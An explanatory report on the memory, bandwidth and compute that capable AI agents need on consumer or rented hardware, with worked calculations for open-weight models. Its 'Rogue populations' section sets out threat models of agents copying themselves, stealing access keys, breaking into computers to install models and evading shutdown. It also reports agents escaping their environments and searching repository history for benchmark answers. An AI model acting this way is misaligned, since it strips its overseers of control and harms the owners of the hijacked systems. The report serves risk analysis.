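# The hardware needed to run capable AI agents outside data centers

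## What an AI agent needs from the machine it runs on

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. The most capable agents run in data centers on processors that an AI company owns or rents, and the company can refuse a request or stop the model. Hobbyists and businesses want to know what an agent would need to run on hardware that no AI company controls, and how capable it could be, because they want AI that is private or cheap. Security researchers want to know because an agent that can run without a company's permission is harder to switch off.

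An AI agent depends mostly on its machine's memory. The machine can't run the agent without enough memory to hold the model, and the agent gets little done unless the machine can also read that memory quickly.

### How a model produces text

A language model consists almost entirely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion of them. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), a paper on compressing this model for agent work, lists its file size as 55.6 gigabytes in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. The paper puts the space for weights on consumer graphics cards at 8 to 32 gigabytes, so the uncompressed file is too large for any of them.

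The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen3.8-27B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

This work, which engineers call inference, has two phases. During prefill, the processor handles the input tokens in parallel. It fetches a block of weights from memory once and applies it to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so prefill speed is usually limited by how much arithmetic the chip can do. During decode, the model writes its output. Each token depends on the one before, so the processor has to read the weights again for every token. A single token requires little arithmetic, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Decode speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth,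 the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from memory.

Suppose a model's weights fill 54 gigabytes and the machine must read all of them to produce each token. A good solid-state disk delivers about 7 gigabytes per second, so each token would take nearly eight seconds, and an output of 10,000 tokens, which is modest for an agent, would take about 21 hours. The same output would take about an hour and 40 minutes with ordinary desktop memory at 90 gigabytes per second, and nine minutes with memory at 1,000 gigabytes per second. Some software improves on these figures by checking several guessed tokens in one pass, and a machine that serves several agents at once can share each pass among them. Neither technique makes a model fast enough to be practical if its weights must be read from disk on every pass.

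Besides the weights, memory holds the KV cache, which contains intermediate results for everything the model has read and written so far. The software keeps these results so that it doesn't reprocess the whole text for each new token. The cache usually grows with the length of the text.

### Graphics memory, unified memory and ordinary RAM

A graphics card, or GPU, has its own memory on the same board as the processor. Memory bandwidth exceeds 1,000 gigabytes per second on high-end consumer cards and is several times higher on data-center GPUs. The main limitation of consumer cards is memory capacity, which reaches only about 32 gigabytes.

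Some computers, including Apple's, instead have unified memory, a single pool shared by the central processor and the graphics processor. The larger machines of this type offer well over 100 gigabytes, so they can hold models too large for any consumer graphics card. They read a model from memory more slowly than a good card does, at roughly 100 to 800 gigabytes per second depending on the chip.

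Ordinary RAM, which comes as plug-in modules, is the easiest memory to expand. On a desktop PC it delivers around 100 gigabytes per second or less, though servers with more memory channels are faster. Software can also split a model that is too large for graphics memory, keeping some of the weights there and the rest in RAM, but the slower RAM then delays every token.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

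How much slow memory slows a model down depends on the model's design. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides most of its layers into many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. An MoE model's total parameter count determines how much memory it fills, while the number of active parameters, those used for a given token, determines how much the processor must read to generate that token.

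An MoE model with 100 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, needs as much memory as a dense model with 100 billion parameters but reads only a twentieth as much data for each token. This suits machines with plenty of slow memory, such as a desktop with a lot of RAM, but helps little on a graphics card whose memory is fast but small. Keeping the unused experts on disk seldom works well because the router selects experts again for every token. The reduction in reads is also smaller during prefill, because thousands of input tokens together use nearly all the experts.

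### Open and closed weights

Running the model also requires a copy of its weights (its parameters). The companies behind most frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date) keep the weights closed. Users send text to the company's servers and receive text back, and the company can watch the traffic or cut off an account. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies. An agent on hardware outside the AI companies' control therefore runs on an open-weight model, unless someone (or the model itself) has stolen closed weights and found a machine large enough for them.

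### One task, from instruction to result

A harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the commands and manages the text given to the model. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make one function in a program work both synchronously (the program waits for the result) and asynchronously (the program carries on in the meantime).

The harness first joins its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the developer's request into one text, and the machine prefills it. The model then decodes a response, which may include some reasoning and ends with a tool call. This is a few lines of structured text that name a tool and say what to do with it, such as search for the function's name. The model can't run the search itself, so the harness runs it and adds the output to the end of the text. The machine prefills the new part and the model decodes the next call.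 This cycle repeats as the agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and reads the errors. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without a tool call, or when time or space runs out.

The model's context is everything it can take into account at one moment, and in this loop it keeps growing. Much of the growth comes from the tools. Kim notes that long tool outputs and file contents can dominate the record of a session. According to Kim, tasks from DeepSWE, a test of programming agents, take an average of about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. That is about the length of a novel, and the machine has to keep the cache for it in memory alongside the weights.

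Time is also limited, since 150 calls in 50 minutes leaves 20 seconds for each. A machine that decodes 10 tokens per second can write at most 200 tokens in that time, and fewer in practice because it also has to read the input and may have to run tools. A computer that answers single questions at a comfortable pace may therefore be very slow for an agent, because the delay recurs on each of the 150 calls.

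Models can also make mistakes on long tasks that more memory would not prevent. In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk on the test, Shi (2026) uses the two-way function as an example. Claude models would explore a repository exhaustively, write the synchronous half and forget the asynchronous one. In the runs that Shi's team examined, Claude models missed part of a multi-part request about two-thirds of the time.

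### DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1

Two tests serve as yardsticks for agents on modest hardware, because researchers have run both compressed and full-size models on them.

DeepSWE, made by the training-data company Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks from 91 active open-source projects in five languages. Datacurve commissioned the tasks, often from people who maintain the projects, and never published the solutions as changes to those projects, so the solutions are less likely to be in a model's training data. The prompts are short for the amount of work they require. Shi gives 2,158 characters for the prompt, 668 lines of code for the reference solution and seven files for an agent to change.

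The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the project's code, and has no internet access. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page, when the agent finishes, the grading software extracts its changes, applies them to a clean copy and runs tests that the agent has never seen. The tests check what the program does, so a solution with a different internal structure can pass. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE also removes the later history from each project. Shi's team had caught agents on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, searching that history for the answer.

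On the public leaderboard, each model attempts the full set four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the results, notes that an agent fails if it runs out of time or overflows its context. The score therefore depends partly on hardware, since the same model can pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one. Shi concedes that the test includes little bug-finding or restructuring of old code, both of which take up much of an engineer's time.

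Terminal-Bench is broader. Its 89 command-line tasks cover scientific computing, security, system administration and machine learning. The evaluation company Vals AI gives the example of training a fastText model, a small text classifier. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) says each task has a written instruction, a container, a set of automatic checks and a worked solution that proves the task can be done. The benchmark comes with its own simple agent, Terminus 2, which *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes as a loop that sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open throughout.

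Terminal-Bench 2.1 repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, nine of them relied on outside software that had since changed. Others were inconsistent, such as one that asked for a query in PostgreSQL but tested for Spark SQL, a different database language. Eight allowed too little processor power, memory or time for even valid solutions to finish reliably. An agent's machine therefore needs processor time and RAM for tools that do work such as compiling a program or training a classifier, on top of what the model uses.

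The repairs raised most scores, in one case by 12 points, so results from the two versions are hard to compare. Snorkel AI has archived version 2.1 and lists versions 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1. The best frontier agents pass more than 80% of the tasks in 2.1, so it is no longer a hard test for them, but it can still show how much capability a small or heavily compressed model has lost.

Both tests measure how well an agent does long stretches of ordinary computer work. Neither requires the agent to find a computer, break into it or set up a copy of itself, so a high score is at best indirect evidence that an agent could keep itself running.

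### Rogue populations

A rogue population is a group of AI agents that run and copy themselves without any person's authority or control. It lasts only as long as new agents start at least as fast as existing ones stop.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one or a few agents might learn to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, creating a population that outlives the task their owner had set. No single party would then be able to shut down the whole population.

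*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical model of how agent populations grow, counts active AI systems that can help add more to the population. A copied file of weights is not counted until a machine runs it, and a controlling agent with several subagents counts as one if they act as one system. Agents drop out of the count when they use up their computing budget, lose access to a machine, or are detected and shut down.

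On this way of counting, hardware limits the population directly, because weights are easy to copy but machines with enough fast memory are much scarcer. The type of hardware also affects how easily anyone could stop the agents. Crawley and Tanaka list several ways for agents to multiply. They could steal paying customers' access keys and run on an AI company's own servers, but the company can cancel those keys. They could also break into other people's computers and install an open-weight model there, or copy their own weights to outside servers, and in both cases the AI company would have no equivalent way to stop them.

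*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic which suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. Such a population would have no central point to shut off, but it would grow slowly, with a doubling time of days. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could already carry out many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

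No such population is known to exist. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that agents have broken out of the environments meant to hold them and into other organizations' systems, as when agents running at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in 2026. Sourbut still classes full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

An agent that escaped, or one that its owner wanted to run independently, could use three kinds of host. Consumer devices are the phones, laptops, gaming PCs and small gadgets that people already own. Rented GPUs are in data centers, but the firms that lease them by the hour are often not AI developers and may know little about what a customer runs. Decentralized networks use the internet to link machines that belong to many owners, so that one model can run across several machines or a stranger can rent idle ones.

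## How much memory a model and its working context take up

A model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory, but the KV cache starts small and can grow larger than the weights during a long task. A few numbers that developers publish are enough to calculate both sizes.

### The weights

A byte has 8 bits, so the weights take up:

weights in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

The parameters of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter, 13.5 GB at 4 bits and 10.1 GB at 3 bits. The smaller sizes require quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely.

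Real files differ slightly from the formula. The 16-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B is 55.6 GB instead of 54 GB because, as Kim notes, it also contains the part that processes images and a module that guesses several tokens ahead. Quantized files contain extra numbers called scales, which the software uses to convert the short codes back into usable values. Developers also tend to leave the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

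Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about 11% larger than its nominal 4-bit format implies. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which comes to 1.4 terabytes (TB) at 4 bits each. Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, added up the files in the download and got 1.56 TB. The 4-bit format attaches an 8-bit scale to every group of 32 numbers, which raises the average to 4.25 bits and the total to about 1.49 TB. Most of the remainder comes from parts that Moonshot AI did not quantize, which include the attention layers, the output layer and the image encoder, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page on the model's configuration. The average over the whole file is about 4.5 bits per weight, which is the figure to use in the formula instead of the nominal 4.

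### Why a mixture of experts needs room for all its experts

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, less than 4% of the total. A machine can't save memory by loading just those, because each layer's router selects parameters only after the earlier layers have processed the token.

Each of Kimi K3's MoE layers has 896 experts, and the router picks 16 of them for each token. If it picked evenly and at random, 256 tokens, which is less than a page of text, would use about 99% of the experts in a layer. Real routers favor some experts, so others would stay idle for longer. But an agent that moves between code, error messages and English will soon need most of them.

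Lookup tables are easier to keep out of fast memory. Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model for phones, has 5.1 billion parameters, but only 2.3 billion are "effective" according to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. Most of the others are in large tables from which the model fetches a few entries per token. DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes much larger tables, with 196 billion parameters, in which the software looks up entries by the last two to four tokens. Since the position of an entry depends only on the text, the software can fetch it from ordinary RAM before the layer needs it, though the machine still needs enough storage for the tables.

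The table below lists open-weight models from phone size upwards. The figures for the Gemma models come from Google DeepMind's model card, and those for Qwen3.8-27B come from the card by Qwen, Alibaba's model team. The figures for Qwen3.8 Flash Next come from the cloud company Vultr, and those for Qwen3.8-Max from ApX, a site that catalogs models. The rest come from Moonshot AI's card, the two DeepSeek reports (the earlier is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). The last column shows the formula's result with all parameters at exactly 4 bits, so real 4-bit files are usually somewhat larger.

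| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | 2.3 billion | 2.6 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 4.5 billion | 4 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | all | 6 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 12.6 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | all | 13.5 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | all | 15.4 GB |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 176 billion (51 billion in lookup tables) | 6 billion | 88 GB |
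| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 188 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion (196 billion in lookup tables) | 16 billion | 374 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1.2 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 TB |

Gemma 4 26B A4B and Qwen3.8-27B need nearly the same amount of memory, although the Gemma model uses a seventh as many parameters per token.

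### The KV cache

An attention layer lets the model use relevant information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. For each later token, the layer computes a query and compares it with all the stored keys. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the layer passes on. The KV cache consists of these keys and values, which don't change once computed.

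A layer runs several of these searches side by side, and each one is called a head. Every KV head stores one key and one value per token, and the length of each is the head dimension. The size of the cache is therefore:

cache in bytes = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value.

Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, but only 16 of them use this kind of attention. The other 48 keep a record of fixed size, so the formula leaves them out. According to the model card, each of the 16 layers has 4 KV heads with a dimension of 256. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token adds 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes. The median DeepSWE context of 92,000 tokens takes up 6.0 GB. The longest context the model supports without special settings, 262,144 tokens, takes up 17.2 GB, which is more than the weights at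 4 bits.

### Attention designs that save memory

These figures would be far higher with the type of attention used in early language models. If all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B used full attention, and each of a layer's 24 query heads had its own keys and values, the cache for 92,000 tokens would take up about 145 GB. No consumer graphics card could hold a quarter of that. Developers have reduced the cache's size in several ways, each of which limits what the model can look up or how it looks it up.

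Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen3.8-27B, 24 query heads share 4 KV heads, so the cache is one-sixth the size it would be if each query head had its own keys and values. The six heads in a group still use different queries, but sharing keys and values limits how much they can specialize.

Latent attention compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers per token. According to the configuration SemiAnalysis lists, each such layer in Kimi K3 stores 576 numbers per token, whereas separate keys and values for all 96 heads would take more than 24,000 per layer. Recovering each head's keys and values from the shared list takes extra arithmetic, and any detail that doesn't fit in the list is lost to every head. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use this kind of cache, so each token adds about 28,000 bytes. That is less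 than half as much as in Qwen3.8-27B, which has a hundredth as many parameters.

In a sliding-window layer, the model looks back only a fixed distance, and the software discards older entries. Gemma 4 31B has 50 layers with a window of 1,024 tokens and 10 global layers that cover the whole context. The sliding layers need at most 0.84 GB in total, compared with 75 GB at 92,000 tokens without the window. The global layers add 7.5 GB at that length, for a total of 8.4 GB. The drawback is that five-sixths of the layers can't directly access older text, so information from a line the agent read 50,000 tokens ago has to come through the 10 global layers.

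*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) measured this model's cache on a server GPU at 3.5 GB for 32,768 tokens and 6.2 GB for twice as many, which agrees closely with the formula. The paper also shows that software may not use a memory saving that a model's design allows. In Gemma's global layers, keys and values come from the same calculation and are partly redundant, so storing 640 numbers per head and token would be enough, but the open programs for running models that Bainsla checked store 1,024. When Bainsla modified one of them, vLLM, to store 640, the total cache fell to 2.6 GB at the shorter length and 4.4 GB at the longer one. Only 2 of 432 test answers changed, which is no more than vary between runs of the original program.

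Linear attention limits cache growth the most, because the memory its layers use stays fixed however long the text is. Each head keeps a square table of numbers and updates it with every token. Qwen3.8-27B has 48 linear layers with 48 tables each, and each table holds 128 × 128 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the tables take up about 150 megabytes. In the growing cache of the model's other layers, 2,300 tokens take up the same amount, so linear attention saves little memory on short texts. At 92,000 tokens, using ordinary layers in place of the 48 linear ones would add 18 GB to that cache.

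A fixed-size table can't hold an exact record of an arbitrarily long text, and new tokens gradually overwrite what earlier ones left. Agents often need an exact file name or error message from much earlier, so Qwen and Moonshot AI make roughly every fourth layer a full-attention layer. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide to running that model, credits these layers with preserving exact recall. The approach has spread quickly. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Qwen's type of linear attention, Gated DeltaNet, dates from late 2024, and several of the leading open models used related designs by mid-2026.

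DeepSeek-AI's recent models combine several of these methods with others. They merge the cache entries of neighboring tokens, and some layers reuse entries from an earlier layer instead of keeping their own. A small indexer then selects the 512 most relevant entries for each token, and the layer doesn't use the rest of the distant text. Each layer also keeps a small window of recent tokens in full. The main cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash grows by only 890 bytes per token, or about 80 megabytes for 92,000 tokens. However, merging loses some detail from individual tokens, and a layer can't use a distant passage that the indexer fails to select.

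It is hard to tell how much such a small cache reduces a model's ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model outperforms its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose cache is four times larger. But the new model also has nearly twice as many parameters, not counting its lookup tables, and DeepSeek-AI improved the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cache.

Even when a context fits in memory, the model may not be able to use it well. Google DeepMind tested the Gemma 4 models on finding the right item among eight similar ones in 128,000 tokens of text. The 31B model scored 66%, the 12B model 43% and E2B 19%. All of them use sliding windows, and their scores differ mainly with size, so a small model with plenty of memory may still lose track of a long task.

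### Storing the cache in fewer bits

The software can also quantize the cache. At 92,000 tokens, this shrinks the cache of Qwen3.8-27B from 6.0 GB to 3.0 GB at 8 bits per number, or to about 1.7 GB at 4 bits, including the scale factors. But rounding a key can change how well it matches a query, and these errors could do more harm in a long context, where attention is divided among many more tokens.

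The best evidence for a 4-bit cache comes from DeepSeek-AI, which uses one in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and reports only a marginal loss of performance. However, DeepSeek-AI simulated the rounding during the last stage of training, which let the model adapt to it, and kept the cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because it was more sensitive. A finished model that someone downloads and switches to a 4-bit cache has neither advantage, so it may lose more performance.

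Bainsla's paper includes a small test of an 8-bit cache on Gemma 4 31B, a model that somebody else had trained. Bainsla used the 8-bit cache as a control, expecting it to change more answers than the 640-number layout did, but found no clear difference. However, most of the questions were school mathematics problems of about 240 tokens, and the longest prompts had 7,700 tokens, a twelfth of the DeepSWE median. Engineers use 8-bit caches at much greater lengths. The server configurations in vLLM's *Kimi K3* recipe combine one with a context of up to a million tokens, though they keep the linear-attention tables at 16 bits or more. The recipe is good evidence that 8-bit caches are workable at such lengths, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost.

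Kim tested compressed models on agent tasks but quantized only the weights, leaving the cache to future work. An 8-bit cache is therefore a reasonable assumption when planning for an agent, but a 4-bit cache is more doubtful unless the developer trained the model for it.

### Memory for one agent and for several

One agent needs memory for the model's weights, its cache, the fixed-size tables of any linear-attention layers, and working space for intermediate results. Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, with a 16-bit cache for 92,000 tokens and 1 GB of working space, takes 20.7 GB. With a cache for the full 262,144 tokens, it takes 31.8 GB. These totals exclude the agent's tools, which can use ordinary RAM or another computer.

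Whether a model fits on a given card can depend on its cache. At 3 bits, the weights of Qwen3.8-27B leave almost 6 GB free on a 16 GB graphics card, but once the agent's context reaches 92,000 tokens, the weights and cache together take up 16.3 GB, not counting any working space. An 8-bit cache would reduce this to 13.3 GB, and Kim wants to quantize the cache to allow long contexts on 16 GB cards.

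Several agents on one machine can share a single copy of the weights, because running a model doesn't change them. Each agent needs its own cache and its own linear-attention tables:

total memory = weights + working space + agents × (cache + fixed tables)

The next table applies this to Qwen3.8-27B with 4-bit weights. It assumes a constant 1 GB of working space, although in practice working space grows somewhat with the number of agents.

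| Agents | 92,000 tokens each, 16-bit cache | 92,000 tokens each, 8-bit cache | 262,144 tokens each, 16-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7 GB | 17.7 GB | 31.8 GB |
| 4 | 39.2 GB | 27.2 GB | 83.8 GB |
| 10 | 76.3 GB | 46.2 GB | 187.8 GB |

Ten agents, each with a 92,000-token context and its own copy of the model, would need 207 GB, so sharing one copy saves almost two-thirds of the memory. But with three or more agents at that context length, the 16-bit caches take up more memory in total than the weights, and compressing the weights further helps less and less.

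The number of agents that fit is often lower than this arithmetic suggests. Bainsla ran Gemma 4 31B with 16-bit weights on an 80 GB GPU, where the weights took up 62.6 GB and left about 16 GB for caches. A context of 32,768 tokens needs 3.5 GB, so four should fit, but the unmodified program could run only three. While it reads in a new context, it temporarily sets aside almost twice the memory that context will need afterwards, and with three agents running, too little was left for a fourth. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would shrink them to 15.4 GB and make room for about 16 agents on the same GPU.

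Software can also waste memory by reserving it for simultaneous requests. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ* warns that allowing more of these requests reduces the context available in the version of Qwen3.8-27B it describes, because the linear-attention tables need memory.

Agents can save memory by sharing part of their caches if their contexts begin with exactly the same text, such as instructions, tool descriptions and project files. If ten agents running Qwen3.8-27B have their first 20,000 tokens in common, the machine can store that part once instead of ten times and save about 12 GB. A full-attention cache has separate entries for each token, so the software can reuse as many of them as match. Sharing is harder with linear attention because its table contains only the latest state, so the software has to save a copy at the exact point where the texts diverge. vLLM saves copies at the ends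 of prompts, at regular intervals if the user wants them, and wherever it sees the same opening text for the second time.

An agent waiting for a tool doesn't need its cache in fast memory. The software can move the cache to RAM or a solid-state disk and bring it back when the tool has finished. A good disk, reading at 7 GB per second, can return a 6 GB cache in just under a second. A machine can therefore host more agents than its fast memory can hold at once, provided that they spend much of their time waiting.

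With the largest models, by contrast, one agent's cache is tiny next to the weights. An agent running Kimi K3 with 92,000 tokens of context needs about 3 GB for its cache and fixed tables, while the weights take up 1.56 TB, so each additional agent adds only about 0.2% to the memory required. Eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, according to a forum post on Hugging Face. In principle, that leaves room for more than 200 such agents, but the real number would be lower because, according to vLLM, the way of splitting the model that gives each user the fastest responses also limits the usable cache.

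## How fast a local agent can run

For every token the model writes, the processor has to read the active weights and the KV cache from memory. The sizes that determine whether an agent fits on a machine therefore also limit its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active weights + bytes of cache read per token)

### How close real machines come to the ceiling

Kim measured the speed of Qwen3.8-27B on one RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia workstation card that reads 1,792 GB per second from memory. The model's 3-bit file takes up 10.1 GB and the cache for 4,000 tokens about 0.3 GB. The card has to read both for each new token, which limits it to about 172 tokens per second, and it generated 89. At 64,000 tokens the cache grows to 4.2 GB and the limit falls to 125 tokens per second, and the card generated 71.

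The longer context slowed the card about as much as the formula predicts. Reading another 3.9 GB should add 2.2 milliseconds to each token, and the increase calculated from the measured speeds is 2.8. Most of the gap between predicted and measured speed is already present at 4,000 tokens. Kim's results with smaller files suggest that this is because part of the time per token doesn't depend on the file's size. A 2-bit file of 6.8 GB is a third smaller than the 3-bit one but runs only a quarter faster, at 112 tokens per second. A straight line through Kim's results gives a fixed time of about 4 milliseconds per token, plus 0.7 milliseconds for each gigabyte, which is not far from the card's limit of 0.56. Some of the fixed time probably goes on unpacking the compressed weights, since the chip has to unpack each one however few bits it occupies.

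Another fixed delay comes from starting the many small programs, called kernels, that make up one pass through the model. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs. With a short context, the slowest GPU, an L4 with 300 GB per second of memory bandwidth, reached 81% of its ceiling, while an H100, with 3,350 GB per second, reached only 27%. When Chen recorded the sequence of kernels once and replayed it as a unit, the H100 ran 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. The H100 was still at about a third of its ceiling, so starting kernels explains only part of the gap.

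The choice of software can affect speed more than the choice of card. On the L4, 4-bit weights should cut the time per token from 62 milliseconds to about a quarter of that. The three programs Chen tried took 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds.

On slow memory, the ceiling is a good guide to actual speed. *Quantization Insights*, a set of tests on AMD's Strix Halo chip, records about 11 tokens per second for a dense 27B model whose file takes up 16 GiB (17.2 GB). The chip's memory delivers 256 GB per second, which sets a ceiling of 15 tokens per second, so 11 is a good result. The page gives an expected speed of at least 40 and attributes the difference to the model's architecture, but that speed would require reading nearly 700 GB per second. An MoE model of similar size reached 75 tokens per second on the same machine because it reads only about a tenth of its weights for each token.

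In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026), an RTX 3090, an older consumer card, reached about 63% of its limit with a small model. A reasonable estimate for a single agent on consumer or workstation hardware with well-matched software is 50% to 80% of the limit.

### Why computation limits prefill

imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an article from the Belgian research institute, gives figures that explain why arithmetic limits prefill but not decode. Nvidia's B200 can do about 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. In decode, a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition. That is one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. In prefill, a block of a thousand input tokens raises that to a thousand operations per byte, well above 280. Newer hardware has widened the gap between arithmetic and memory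 speed: according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the H100 has more bandwidth than its predecessor, the A100, but its arithmetic speed grew by more.

The number of operations in prefill is about:

operations = 2 × active parameters × input tokens

Reading 92,000 tokens with a 27B model takes 2 × 27 billion × 92,000, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. In Qwen3.8-27B, attention adds another 1.7 × 10¹⁵, a third more, because each of the 16 full-attention layers compares every token with all the earlier ones. The number of attention operations grows with the square of the length, so it would exceed the number of other operations at around 275,000 tokens.

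A workstation card that sustains 250 trillion operations per second would finish the calculation in 27 seconds, while a laptop that sustains 10 trillion would take 11 minutes to produce its first word.

Storing the weights in fewer bits speeds up prefill only if the chip also does the arithmetic at lower precision, because the number of operations stays the same. Minima reports that its version of Qwen3.8-27B, with both weights and intermediate values in 4 bits, has the fastest prefill of those it compared. An MoE model saves more because it uses only its active parameters for each token. Apart from attention, a model with 3 billion active parameters needs a ninth as many operations as a dense 27B model.

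### Prefix caching

An agent's harness resends the entire text to the model with every tool call. In imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, Qwen3.8-27B attempted 64 programming tasks on one H200, a data-center GPU. The model received 330 to 446 million input tokens in total, depending on the harness, or 5 to 7 million per task.

The machine has already processed nearly all of this text. With prefix caching, the software reuses the KV cache from the previous call up to the first difference in the text and prefills only the rest. In imec's runs with the Claude Code harness, 97% of input tokens were in the cache, which left about 180,000 to process per task. Processing those takes 40 seconds on the workstation card above and 17 minutes on the laptop, not counting the time for attention.

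A harness can easily lose this saving by putting the current time at the top of its instructions. Each prompt then differs from the previous one at the first line, and the software has to process everything after that line again. imec encountered a caching fault in one release of Claude Code that cut the share of reused tokens to 30%. At that rate, prefill for the same task would take about 18 minutes on the workstation card and more than seven hours on the laptop.

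### Batching

Decode uses so little of the chip's arithmetic capacity that one machine can generate tokens for several agents at once. In each pass, the chip reads the weights once and uses them to compute one new token for every agent. The formula therefore counts the weights only once, but each agent adds its own cache.

On a card with 1,792 GB per second of memory bandwidth, Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits can generate at most 130 tokens per second for one agent with a 4,000-token context, and about 1,110 in total for ten such agents. With 92,000-token contexts, the limit is 92 for one agent and only 244 in total for ten, because reading the ten agents' caches takes up most of the chip's time. Batching therefore increases total speed much less for long-running agents than for short chatbot questions.

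An MoE model also gains less from a small batch, because different agents' tokens use different experts. A post on Nvidia's forum, *North Mini Code in NVFP4*, gives speeds for a 30-billion-parameter MoE model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. The model generated about 52 tokens per second for one user and 84 in total for two.

Data centers can fill much larger batches. In imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, an H200 comfortably served 32 programming agents running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an MoE model with 3 billion active parameters. A DGX Spark ran one agent slowly, and requests began to time out with more than one or two agents. The H200 has a similar amount of memory and about 18 times the memory bandwidth, but it generated at least 30 times as many tokens per second.

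Larger batches raise total output only up to a point. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four H200s, imec got a total of 1,381 tokens per second from 32 sessions and 1,717 from 64, so each agent ran at less than two-thirds of its 32-session speed. Beyond 64 sessions, total output collapsed, which imec attributes to the serving software's default settings and how it divides time and cache space between prefill and decode.

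vLLM (2026) reports up to 130,000 tokens per second per GPU for agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That total includes input tokens, most of which agents reuse from one call to the next, so it isn't comparable with the decode speeds above.

### Speculative decoding and multi-token prediction

A single agent can also use the idle arithmetic capacity through speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process input. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check and replaces the failed token with one from the main model. Each pass yields at least one token, and with a suitable acceptance rule, the text has the same statistical properties as text from the main model alone.

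Multi-token prediction (MTP) builds the drafter into the main model as one or more extra layers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, describes reusing one layer to draft longer runs of tokens. Qwen3.8-27B has one MTP layer, according to Brieger's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* (2026). Kim's files leave that layer out, so the speeds of 89 and 71 tokens per second don't benefit from it.

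Speed depends on how many tokens are accepted at each check, which *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) calls the acceptance length. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tested MTP with two drafted tokens, so each pass could yield at most three. The median was between 2.37 and 2.60 tokens per pass, depending on the type of text. The real speedup was smaller because drafting and checking take time. primitive-ai reports speed gains of up to 101% from using a separate drafter with a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B.

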